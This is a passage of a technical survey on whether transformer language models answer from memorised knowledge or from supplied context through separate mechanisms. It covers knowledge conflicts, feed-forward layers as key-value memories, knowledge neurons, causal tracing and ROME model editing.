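# Recall from memory and use of supplied context in transformer language models: are the two pathways separate, and can a detector tell them apart?

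## Two sources for one answer, and what it would mean to tell them apart

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017, and they can answer a factual question from two sources. The first is parametric knowledge, the many facts that training on large amounts of text leaves recoverable from the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Answering from these facts is called recall. The second is the supplied context, which is any text in the prompt that the model may draw on. Answering from it is called grounding. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) depends on grounding, because a search system adds documents to the prompt and the model should answer from them. Researchers have asked whether recall and grounding use separate parts of the network, and whether someone observing the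 network's internal activity could tell which of them produced a given answer.

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, use a passage which implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the model then answers Rome, it has used the passage, and if it answers Paris, it has relied on memory. The answer shows which source the model used because the two sources disagree, which is called a knowledge conflict. If the passage instead places the tower in Paris, the model answers Paris, and as Monea and colleagues point out, that answer could come from memory (recall), from the passage (grounding) or from a mixture of both. Much of what a RAG system retrieves is presumably also true and familiar to the model from training.

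Asking a model where its answer came from may not reveal the source. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model gives "Paris" as France's capital both with a supporting document and with an irrelevant one. It attributes the answer to the context when the document is supporting and to its own knowledge when the document is irrelevant. These reports seem correct, but the model would give the same ones if it merely checked, after answering, whether the document contained the word. The paper tests rival mechanisms of this general kind, including one in which the model judges its finished answer against its parametric knowledge.

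### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. An embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector, and the network keeps one running vector for each token position. This is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its own output to it. If $h_k^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $k$ after layer $l$, then in the notation of Monea and colleagues

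$$h_k^{(l)} = h_k^{(l-1)} + a_k^{(l)} + m_k^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how relevant the other available positions are to the current one, then brings over a weighted mixture of their contents. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward layer (also called an MLP or FFN), a small two-layer network that processes every position separately. Its only input is the vector at that position, which already includes $a$. After the last layer, the model normalises the final position's vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these into probabilities.

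A feed-forward layer has no access to other positions, so a supplied passage can reach the position where the answer appears only through attention. Recall also needs attention. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the last token is "of", and the model must bring information about the tower forward from an earlier position before it can produce "Paris". The two sources therefore cannot be strictly divided into attention for context and feed-forward layers for memory, though feed-forward layers could still store the facts as key-value pairs.

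Studies of recall usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the experimenter measures the probability the model assigns to the object. Replacing Paris with Rome makes the triplet counterfactual. The subject's name often spans several tokens, and the last of these matters most in recall studies.

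### Factual answers and grounded answers

A factual answer is true of the world. A grounded answer is consistent with the supplied context. The tower example yields every combination:

| Passage places the tower in | Answer | Factual? | Grounded? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Rome | no | yes | context |
| Rome | Paris | yes | no | memory |
| Rome | Naples | no | no | unclear |
| Paris | Paris | yes | yes | cannot tell from the answer |

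A model that is better at recalling facts from memory is not necessarily better at using supplied context. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores models separately on closed-book questions and on long answers that must stay within a given document. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the closed-book questions (76.4 against 63.2 per cent) but lower on the document-based answers (69.0 against 74.2). These scores measure only outputs, though, and could differ in this way even if a single mechanism handled both tasks.

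Models do not reliably favour either memory or context, so the source of an answer cannot be guessed from a model's habits. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, covers studies in which models rely on memory and others in which they follow the document. Much of the disagreement may come from experimental set-up. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence in front of a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When each model had first committed to its own answer, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent.

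Smaller changes to the prompt also affect whether a model answers from memory or context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement about a capital city and then asked for the capital. Rewording only the question shifted reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points according to the abstract, and up to 95 according to the results. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, inserting a paragraph on plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers from context from 29 to 93 per cent. In several other model families, similar filler pushed answers back towards memory. A detector therefore has to assess each answer individually, because a model's average behaviour is a poor predictor of which source it will use for the next prompt.

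### How a supplied fact goes wrong

A model can ignore a passage that it should use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage, which either agreed with the model's existing belief or contradicted it. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its belief with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with it.

The opposite failure is to copy from a passage that is false or irrelevant. Sun and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 to rely only on its own knowledge and to treat the passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage, 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradicting one and 71.8 per cent with an implausible contradicting one, so the plausibility of the contradiction seems to matter more than disagreement itself. Context can also do harm without supplying the wrong answer. *Understanding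 the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that context suppresses a model's use of facts it demonstrably has, though less so when the context is irrelevant.

Blending of the two sources in one answer is harder to see. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a few sentences about the Boeing 717, a twin-engine jet airliner, and asked it to describe the aircraft "with this information". The answer repeated the sentences and added that the aircraft carries up to 117 passengers, which the prompt did not mention. Across nine models, with longer contexts, about 30 per cent of the sentences in an answer did not follow from the context. Such additions may be true and even welcome, but they become misuse when the user wanted only what the documents contain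 and cannot tell which parts of the answer come from them.

An answer can also match the passage by coincidence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that recalls Berlin as Germany's capital, finds a document that agrees, and cites it. The citation supports the correct answer, but the document played no part in producing that answer. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. They tested Command-R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, by appending short phrases from its cited answers to other documents. The model then cited the altered document in 57 per cent of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 per cent when it was random. This shows that the model attaches citations partly by matching words, but not that the answers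 came from memory, since the model could have taken an answer from one document and credited another.

Methods that only compare the text of an answer with the text of the context cannot detect when a model recalls something that the context also happens to contain. Tao and colleagues count a sentence as parametric only if the context does not entail it. Under the labelling rules in *CiteEval* (2025), annotators likewise label a claim as model knowledge only if they cannot find it in the context or infer it from the context. Under either rule, if a model recalls the answer "Paris" from memory and the supplied passage also supports that answer, it counts as coming from the context.

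### What "separate" can mean

Saying that recall and grounding are separate can mean at least three things, which papers often conflate. The first is that some attention heads or feed-forward layers perform recall and others perform grounding, so that disabling one set damages only the corresponding ability. The second is that the vectors inside the model differ, on average, between answers from memory and answers from context, whichever components produce them. The third, which an operator of a RAG system needs, is that a detector can identify the source of a single answer from the model's internal activity.

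A detector can succeed where no division of labour exists. Suppose that one component does both jobs and adds the vector

$$v + s\,u$$

to the residual stream. Here $v$ encodes the answer, $u$ is a fixed direction unrelated to it, and $s$ is $+1$ if the component found the answer in the passage and $-1$ if it did not. A classifier that reads the sign along $u$ labels every answer correctly. Yet there are no separate components: removing this one destroys recall and grounding together.

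A difference in average signals also doesn't guarantee a useful detector. Suppose that readings along $u$ follow bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of answer, with means 0.2 standard deviations apart. A thousand answers of each kind would leave little doubt that the means differ. But given one answer from memory and one from context, a detector using that reading would correctly tell which was which only about 56 per cent of the time.

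Even if memory and context were handled by perfectly separate components, it would be hard to name the source of an answer when the two agree, because both may push the model towards the same answer. If the answer stays the same when the passage is deleted, and also when the memory is erased, we need a convention for which one to call the source. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) tries to identify the dominant source, which is sensible but assumes that one source dominates. In the paper's tests, answering from misleading context when memory was needed raised errors by up to about 70 per cent, and answering from memory when context was needed raised them by about 30 per cent. The model still made many errors when it used the right source, so source attribution (deciding which source an answer came from) cannot establish whether the answer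 is true.

### Kinds of evidence, and four tools

Correlation, intervention and prediction support different claims. A correlational study might find that a feed-forward layer is more active when the model answers from memory. That supports the claim about signals, but the layer could still have no effect on the answer. An intervention changes the layer's output and measures what happens to the answer. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the layer has a causal effect, at least for that prompt and that kind of change. A claim about components needs this kind of evidence. A predictive test measures how often a rule fitted to some answers correctly labels new ones. The rule needs no causal account and can succeed for the wrong reason. Boer and colleagues trained classifiers on only the text of their prompts, not the model's internals, and slight differences in wording between the two kinds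 of prompt were enough to produce F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms).

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. In its simplest form, it takes a vector $h$ from the residual stream and computes $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from labelled examples and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classifies probing as a correlational method. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

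The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into word probabilities by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix early: $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(l)})\,W_U)$. The tuned lens, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as a refinement, first applies a learned correction to the vector. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the context's answer and the remembered one, layer by layer, and found that the two separate decisively only in the second half of the network. The method suits cases where the passage and memory conflict, because when both favour Paris there is only one answer to follow, and we can't tell from its rising probability where it came from.

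Ablation is an intervention that removes or blanks a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, to see how the model's answer changes. If the model then fails, it may be because the component held the fact, or because later layers received a vector unlike any they received in training.

A detector's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. (The 56 per cent above is an AUC of 0.56.) A detector with a high AUC can still work poorly in practice, because AUC doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. Suppose 5 per cent of a system's answers ignore the documents, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. About two in three of its alarms would then be false.

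## What the weights and activations of feed-forward layers show

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out. The case for treating these layers as a store of facts starts from what they compute. If $x$ is the input vector at one position, and we leave out bias terms, the layer's output is

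$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

$K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, and $f$ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of $K$ is a key $k_i$, a pattern that the layer compares with the input by taking a dot product. The matching row of $V$ is a value $v_i$, a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match:

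$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

A key and its value together make up one unit, or neuron, and $m_i$ is its activation.

Take $x = (1,0,1)$, with two keys $k_1 = (1,0,1)$ and $k_2 = (0,1,0)$, and let $f$ be ReLU. The dot products are 2 and 0, so the layer adds $2v_1$ and nothing from $v_2$. Suppose the unembedding matrix gives $v_1$ a score of 3 for Paris and 0.5 for Rome. If no other component contributes, and we ignore the final normalisation, the logits are 6 and 1. Paris then gets $e^6/(e^6+e^1)$, or about 99 per cent, of the probability that the two words share. But other components can change the output, so $k_1$ and $v_1$ are not simply a question and its remembered answer. If an attention head had also copied Rome from a passage and added 5 to Rome's logit, the two words would tie, even though the unit with key $k_1$ would be exactly as active as before.

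### What the missing normalisation changes

Geva and colleagues took the terms key and value from neural memories, an earlier design in which a network looks up stored vectors. The formula there is almost the same:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V$$

Softmax forces the weights on the values to be positive and to sum to 1, so the memory returns a weighted average. In the example the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so some of $v_2$ would be included even though its key did not match at all. With $x = (-1,0,-1)$, which matches neither key, the ReLU layer adds nothing, while the softmax memory still returns an average, mostly $v_2$. In a feed-forward layer, each unit's weight also doesn't depend on the other units. If a third key were identical to $k_1$, the layer would add $2v_1 + 2v_3$, whereas softmax would cut the weight on $v_1$ from 0.88 to 0.47.

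Attention has the softmax form too. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe attention and feed-forward layers as the same general kind of memory. Attention computes its keys and values from the tokens in the prompt and discards them afterwards, while those of a feed-forward layer stay fixed once training ends. Zhong, Xu and colleagues regard normalisation mainly as an aid to stable training, and consider it less important than how sharply each component matches inputs to keys. The ReLU in a feed-forward layer matches less precisely than the exponential in softmax, and they hypothesise that this lets several unrelated facts share a key. Their evidence is indirect. When researchers at Anthropic replaced ReLU with a sharper function, individual units became easier to interpret but the model did worse on TriviaQA, a test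 of factual knowledge.

Many recent models use a gated version of the layer, in which $m_i = (g_i \cdot x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(k_i \cdot x)$, where $g_i$ is a second learned vector and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The layer can still be read as keys and values, but $m_i$ can now be negative. When it is, the layer subtracts the value and suppresses the words it would otherwise promote.

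Any two-layer network of this form has keys and values, even one with random weights, so this algebra is not evidence that a model stores facts. That claim depends on what $K$ and $V$ contain after training.

### Which texts activate a key

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They sampled ten of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. For each sampled unit, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled repeated words or phrases as shallow patterns and repeated topics as semantic ones.

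The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 5 responded to text ending in "press", whether the word meant journalists or pushing a button. Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards. One key in layer 16, for example, responded to text about television shows. These patterns describe the wording or topic of a text rather than state a fact.

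The method also uses only the 25 sentence beginnings, out of some 100 million, that activate a key most strongly, so it provides little evidence about what moderate activation means. Its threshold of three matches in 25 is also low.

For a unit to work as a memory, its value should supply what comes after the pattern in its key. Geva and colleagues tested this by, in effect, applying the logit lens to each value and checking whether the top word was the one that followed the text that triggered the key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate climbed, reaching 3.5 per cent, against 0.0004 per cent for a random word. The matches in the upper layers are therefore too frequent to be chance, but even at the peak the two words differ for more than 96 per cent of units. Matches may be rare in the lower layers partly because those layers encode words differently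 from the output matrix, which would make their values unreadable by this method whatever they contain.

The successful predictions look more like common phrases than facts. One value's top word was "part", which was the correct next word for 92 per cent of its key's 50 strongest triggers, including a sentence that broke off after "owing in large". Another value promoted "jail", which fitted "sentenced to twenty days in" but only 4 per cent of the triggers overall.

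Many units usually act together, unlike the single unit in the worked example. On 4,000 pieces of text from outside the training set, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's units were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000 units. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the top word of the layer's summed output differed from the top word of every individual unit. When at least one unit's top word matched, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60 per cent of the time.

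### Values that promote concepts

If hundreds of values add up to one output, a single value's top word may be the wrong thing to look at. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) looks at each value's 30 highest-scoring words instead. A unit adds $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of word $w$, where $e_w$ is that word's vector in the output matrix. The dot product depends only on the weights, so anyone can rank the vocabulary by it without running the model. The activation $m_i$ scales the unit's contribution for a given input.

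Annotators searched these lists for concepts shared by at least four words, using 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 per cent of the top words belonged to some concept, compared with 22.7 per cent for random vectors with similar statistics. In GPT-2, the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. Annotators therefore see some concepts in noise, but about twice as many in real values. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. Such a value helps determine what type of word comes next, and it would be equally useful whether the particular drink came from training or from a passage in the prompt.

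In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues also revised a guess from the earlier one, that a feed-forward layer might work by vetoing the top-ranked word. They compared words that rose to the top and stayed there with words that a layer displaced from the top. In GPT-2, the ten largest contributions gave the rising words an average score of 1.3 and the falling words 0.1. So the falling words were mostly overtaken rather than pushed down, although in the last few layers some units did strongly lower the top-ranked word's score.

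They then picked ten GPT-2 values whose top words were harmless or polite, and fixed their activations at a high level. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the text became somewhat less fluent. This is good evidence that a value's top words predict its effect when its activation is forced high. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for facts, or whether GPT-2 relies on those values in ordinary use.

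### Are units the right thing to read?

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and this has led interpretability researchers to look for something cleaner. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that they train to copy a model's activations through a wide hidden layer, with a penalty that keeps most of that layer at zero. The hope is that each hidden unit, called a feature, will then stand for one thing. Its formula is

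$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

which has the same shape as a feed-forward layer. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore asked whether the extra network finds anything better than the units already in the model.

They ran both through SAEBench, a set of tests for features, on five models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the explanation test, a language model summarises what activates a feature and then uses the summary to predict where else it will be active. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the features to predict a property such as sentiment. Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as words starting with S, is split across features. The disentanglement test asks whether features can separate two properties that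 tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. The results for a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B were:

| Test | Feed-forward units | Sparse autoencoder | Feed-forward units, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Disentanglement | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 |

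Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders offer only a limited advantage, which seems fair for the first two rows. The gap in disentanglement is larger, though they warn that this score is unstable. The last column is more relevant to the question of stored facts. A layer with random weights has learned nothing, yet it scores 0.679 on explanation, close to the trained layer's 0.710. Evidently, a unit can have an activation pattern that can be described without holding any knowledge.

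One author also rated 50 features of each kind by hand, without knowing which was which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the feed-forward units and 35 of the autoencoder features. In the 2020 study, by contrast, annotators found a pattern for every key. The two studies used different models and different standards. In the 2020 study, a pattern could count even if it covered only three of a key's 25 texts.

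Another of their tests deals directly with facts. It measures whether editing features can change one attribute of a thing, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Edits to feed-forward units in Gemma-2-2B changed the intended attribute about 1.2 per cent of the time, and edits to autoencoder features did so 0.2 per cent of the time. Both left the other attributes unchanged at least 95 per cent of the time, but an edit with no effect would score 100 per cent on that measure.

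Reading only the most active units doesn't solve the problem, because they are easier to explain but contribute only a small part of the layer's output. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active units for each token, the explanation score rose to 0.772, about the same as the autoencoder's, but those units accounted for only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output.

### Knowledge neurons

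The studies so far started from units and asked what they respond to. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from a fact and searched for the units behind it. They used BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks from the text on both sides, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each unit in each feed-forward layer they computed an attribution score:

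$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the unit's actual activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer when we set the activation to a chosen level. The integral follows that probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal level. If nothing else changes, the score equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability that the answer would lose if this one unit were silent. (They approximated the integral in 20 steps.)

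A high score on one prompt might reflect its grammar or wording. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only the units that scored highly on most of the versions. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. The number of neurons per fact is small partly because they adjusted the filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

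Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. Doing the same to units chosen for being highly active lowered it by only 1.47 and 1.27 per cent respectively. So the search finds units that causally affect the probability of the correct answer for these prompts. But these changes are relative. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.80, a fall of 29 per cent leaves it at 0.57, and the model still gives it.

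The neurons also seem to respond to more than the answer word. For the fact about Dublin, web sentences stating that it was Ireland's capital produced activations of about 6, while a sentence that mentioned Dublin and Ireland but only praised a visit produced −0.30. This is evidence against the neurons merely promoting "Dublin" wherever it fits, although the paper shows only the two highest and two lowest sentences for each of three facts. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the value vectors of a fact's neurons to favour a different answer, that answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons.

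### The objection from grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar instead of facts about the world. They looked for the BERT neurons behind the choice between "this" and "these", which depends on whether the noun is singular or plural. The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, and the plural neuron appeared for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Grammar was localised about as tightly as facts were, and in the same top layers.

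Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these", "several" and other plural words, but also of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule. Editing the neurons also had little effect on the model's actual choices, reversing at most 5.2 per cent of its grammatical preferences. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which the method produced the intended new answer 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge.

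The grammar result damages the case for a special store of facts, though perhaps less than claimed, since a memory could hold both facts and grammatical habits. It does undermine the inference from localisation. If the procedure finds a handful of neurons for plural agreement, then finding a handful for a fact about Dublin is only weak evidence of such a store.

Niu and colleagues also require knowledge to work in both directions. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still treated Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with Ottawa. We would expect this from the key-value formula, in which a key that matches "the capital of Canada" leads to a value for the city, but nothing leads from the city back to the country. If knowledge must be reversible, the model has none here, but the feed-forward layers can still be described as a memory if the question is only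 which weights produce the answer.

Redundancy could also explain the low success rates. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), which predates the critique, reports that several neurons can hold the same fact and that only one of them has to be active for the model to recall it. Silencing one would then not remove the fact. This would reconcile the thesis with many failed edits, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute, because any null result could mean that a spare neuron remains. A fair test would silence the whole set at once and check that unrelated facts remain intact. The paper warns that silencing the set could damage other facts, since each of these neurons may be used for them too.

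Later defenders of the thesis accept part of the critique. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) cites it among the known limitations but holds that the approach is still useful. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) accepts that the thesis has limits and tries to repair it. It objects that critics either list problems without explaining them or abandon the thesis. Niu and colleagues favor studying the whole circuit, including attention, rather than only the feed-forward weights.

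The fill-in-the-blank prompts contain no passage that gives the answer, so they cannot show whether a fact's neurons also activate when the model reads the fact instead of recalling it. Neither side addresses this gap. The neurons may well activate in both cases, because $x$ already includes attention's output. In the worked example, the third coordinate of $(1,0,1)$ could come from the tower's name or from a passage about Paris, and the unit's activation would be 2 either way.

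## Interventions on recall when no context competes

Dai and colleagues searched for knowledge neurons only in feed-forward layers, so they could not have found facts stored elsewhere. A fairer test applies the same intervention to attention and feed-forward layers in one model, using prompts that don't contain the answer so that the model can only recall it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known test of this kind, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

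### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding internal states that can repair the model's answer after the prompt is damaged. One prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The model runs three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The model will probably now give a wrong answer.
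3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean value of one vector, at one token and one layer. Later layers then compute from this mixture of clean and corrupted vectors.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer in the clean, corrupted and restored runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

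Suppose the noise lowers the model's probability for "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.10, and restoring one vector raises it to 0.50. The total effect is 0.80 and that vector's indirect effect is 0.40. So the vector carries much of the information that the noise destroyed, though an earlier component may have put it there.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 points after rounding. Restoring a single vector helped most in two places. The first, the last prompt token in the final layers, is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The second was the last subject token in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15.

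To see which components were responsible, they restored only feed-forward outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention layers centred on layer 32 raised the answer's probability to 16.5 per cent, a gain of about 8 points.

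In another test, they restored a clean vector at the last subject token while holding the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did. This change did not appear when they held attention outputs fixed instead. This suggests that feed-forward layers in between change the subject's vector in a way that later layers need.

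From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesise that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add memorised properties of it, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Individual facts don't always fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", recall of Microsoft depended mainly on the token "Windows" rather than the last subject token, "Player". In two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), attention had a more visible effect in the first layers at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts there.

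### How much the peak depends on the noise

The sharp peak in the middle layers depends a good deal on how the experimenter damages the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, which leaves the prompt as ordinary text. On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five feed-forward layers at a time gave a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects.

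Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some heads normally place 0.58 of their attention on Mary. Adding noise to the second "John" made these heads split their attention, with 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. The noise removed information, as intended, but also disrupted the heads that use it.

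The results also depended on whether layers were restored together or singly, and on how the effect was measured. When Zhang and Nanda used noise and restored three, five or ten feed-forward layers together, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times what they got by restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. With noise, feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had 1.74 times the effect of those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability. When measured by the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one, the ratio was 0.77, so the last subject token no longer stood out.

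Zhang and Nanda don't claim the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues had also tried other kinds of noise and found smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that if the noise is only slightly weaker, the model can still answer correctly. Feed-forward layers at the subject probably do have a role despite these objections, but the exact location and height of the peak are much less certain.

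Swapping also misses components that do the same thing in both runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing the two can reveal components that treat Merkel and Biden differently, but not those that make the answer a country. Causal tracing damages only the subject, so it can similarly miss components that respond only to the relation.

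### Writing a new fact into one matrix

If a feed-forward layer stores facts, changing the right weights should change one fact and leave others alone. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the layer's second weight matrix as a linear associative memory. Such a memory is a matrix $W$ that satisfies $Wk \approx v$ for many pairs of a key $k$ and a stored vector $v$. In ROME, the key is the vector of all the layer's unit activations at the last subject token, whereas in the key-value formula for feed-forward layers, each unit has its own key.

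To store a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, ROME looks for a matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C = KK^\top$ describes which keys usually occur, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1,0)$. The key $(0,1)$ then returns exactly what it did before, while $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with $k_*$, shifts by 0.6 of the full change. An edit can therefore spill over to other subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

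ROME obtains $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the last token of the subject's name when the name follows each of 50 short random texts. It finds $v_*$ by optimising a layer output so that the model gives the new answer while its completions of "[subject] is a" change little.

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", and tested edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The figures are percentages of cases:

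| Edit | New answer more likely than the true one | Same, on rephrased prompts | True answer still more likely for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

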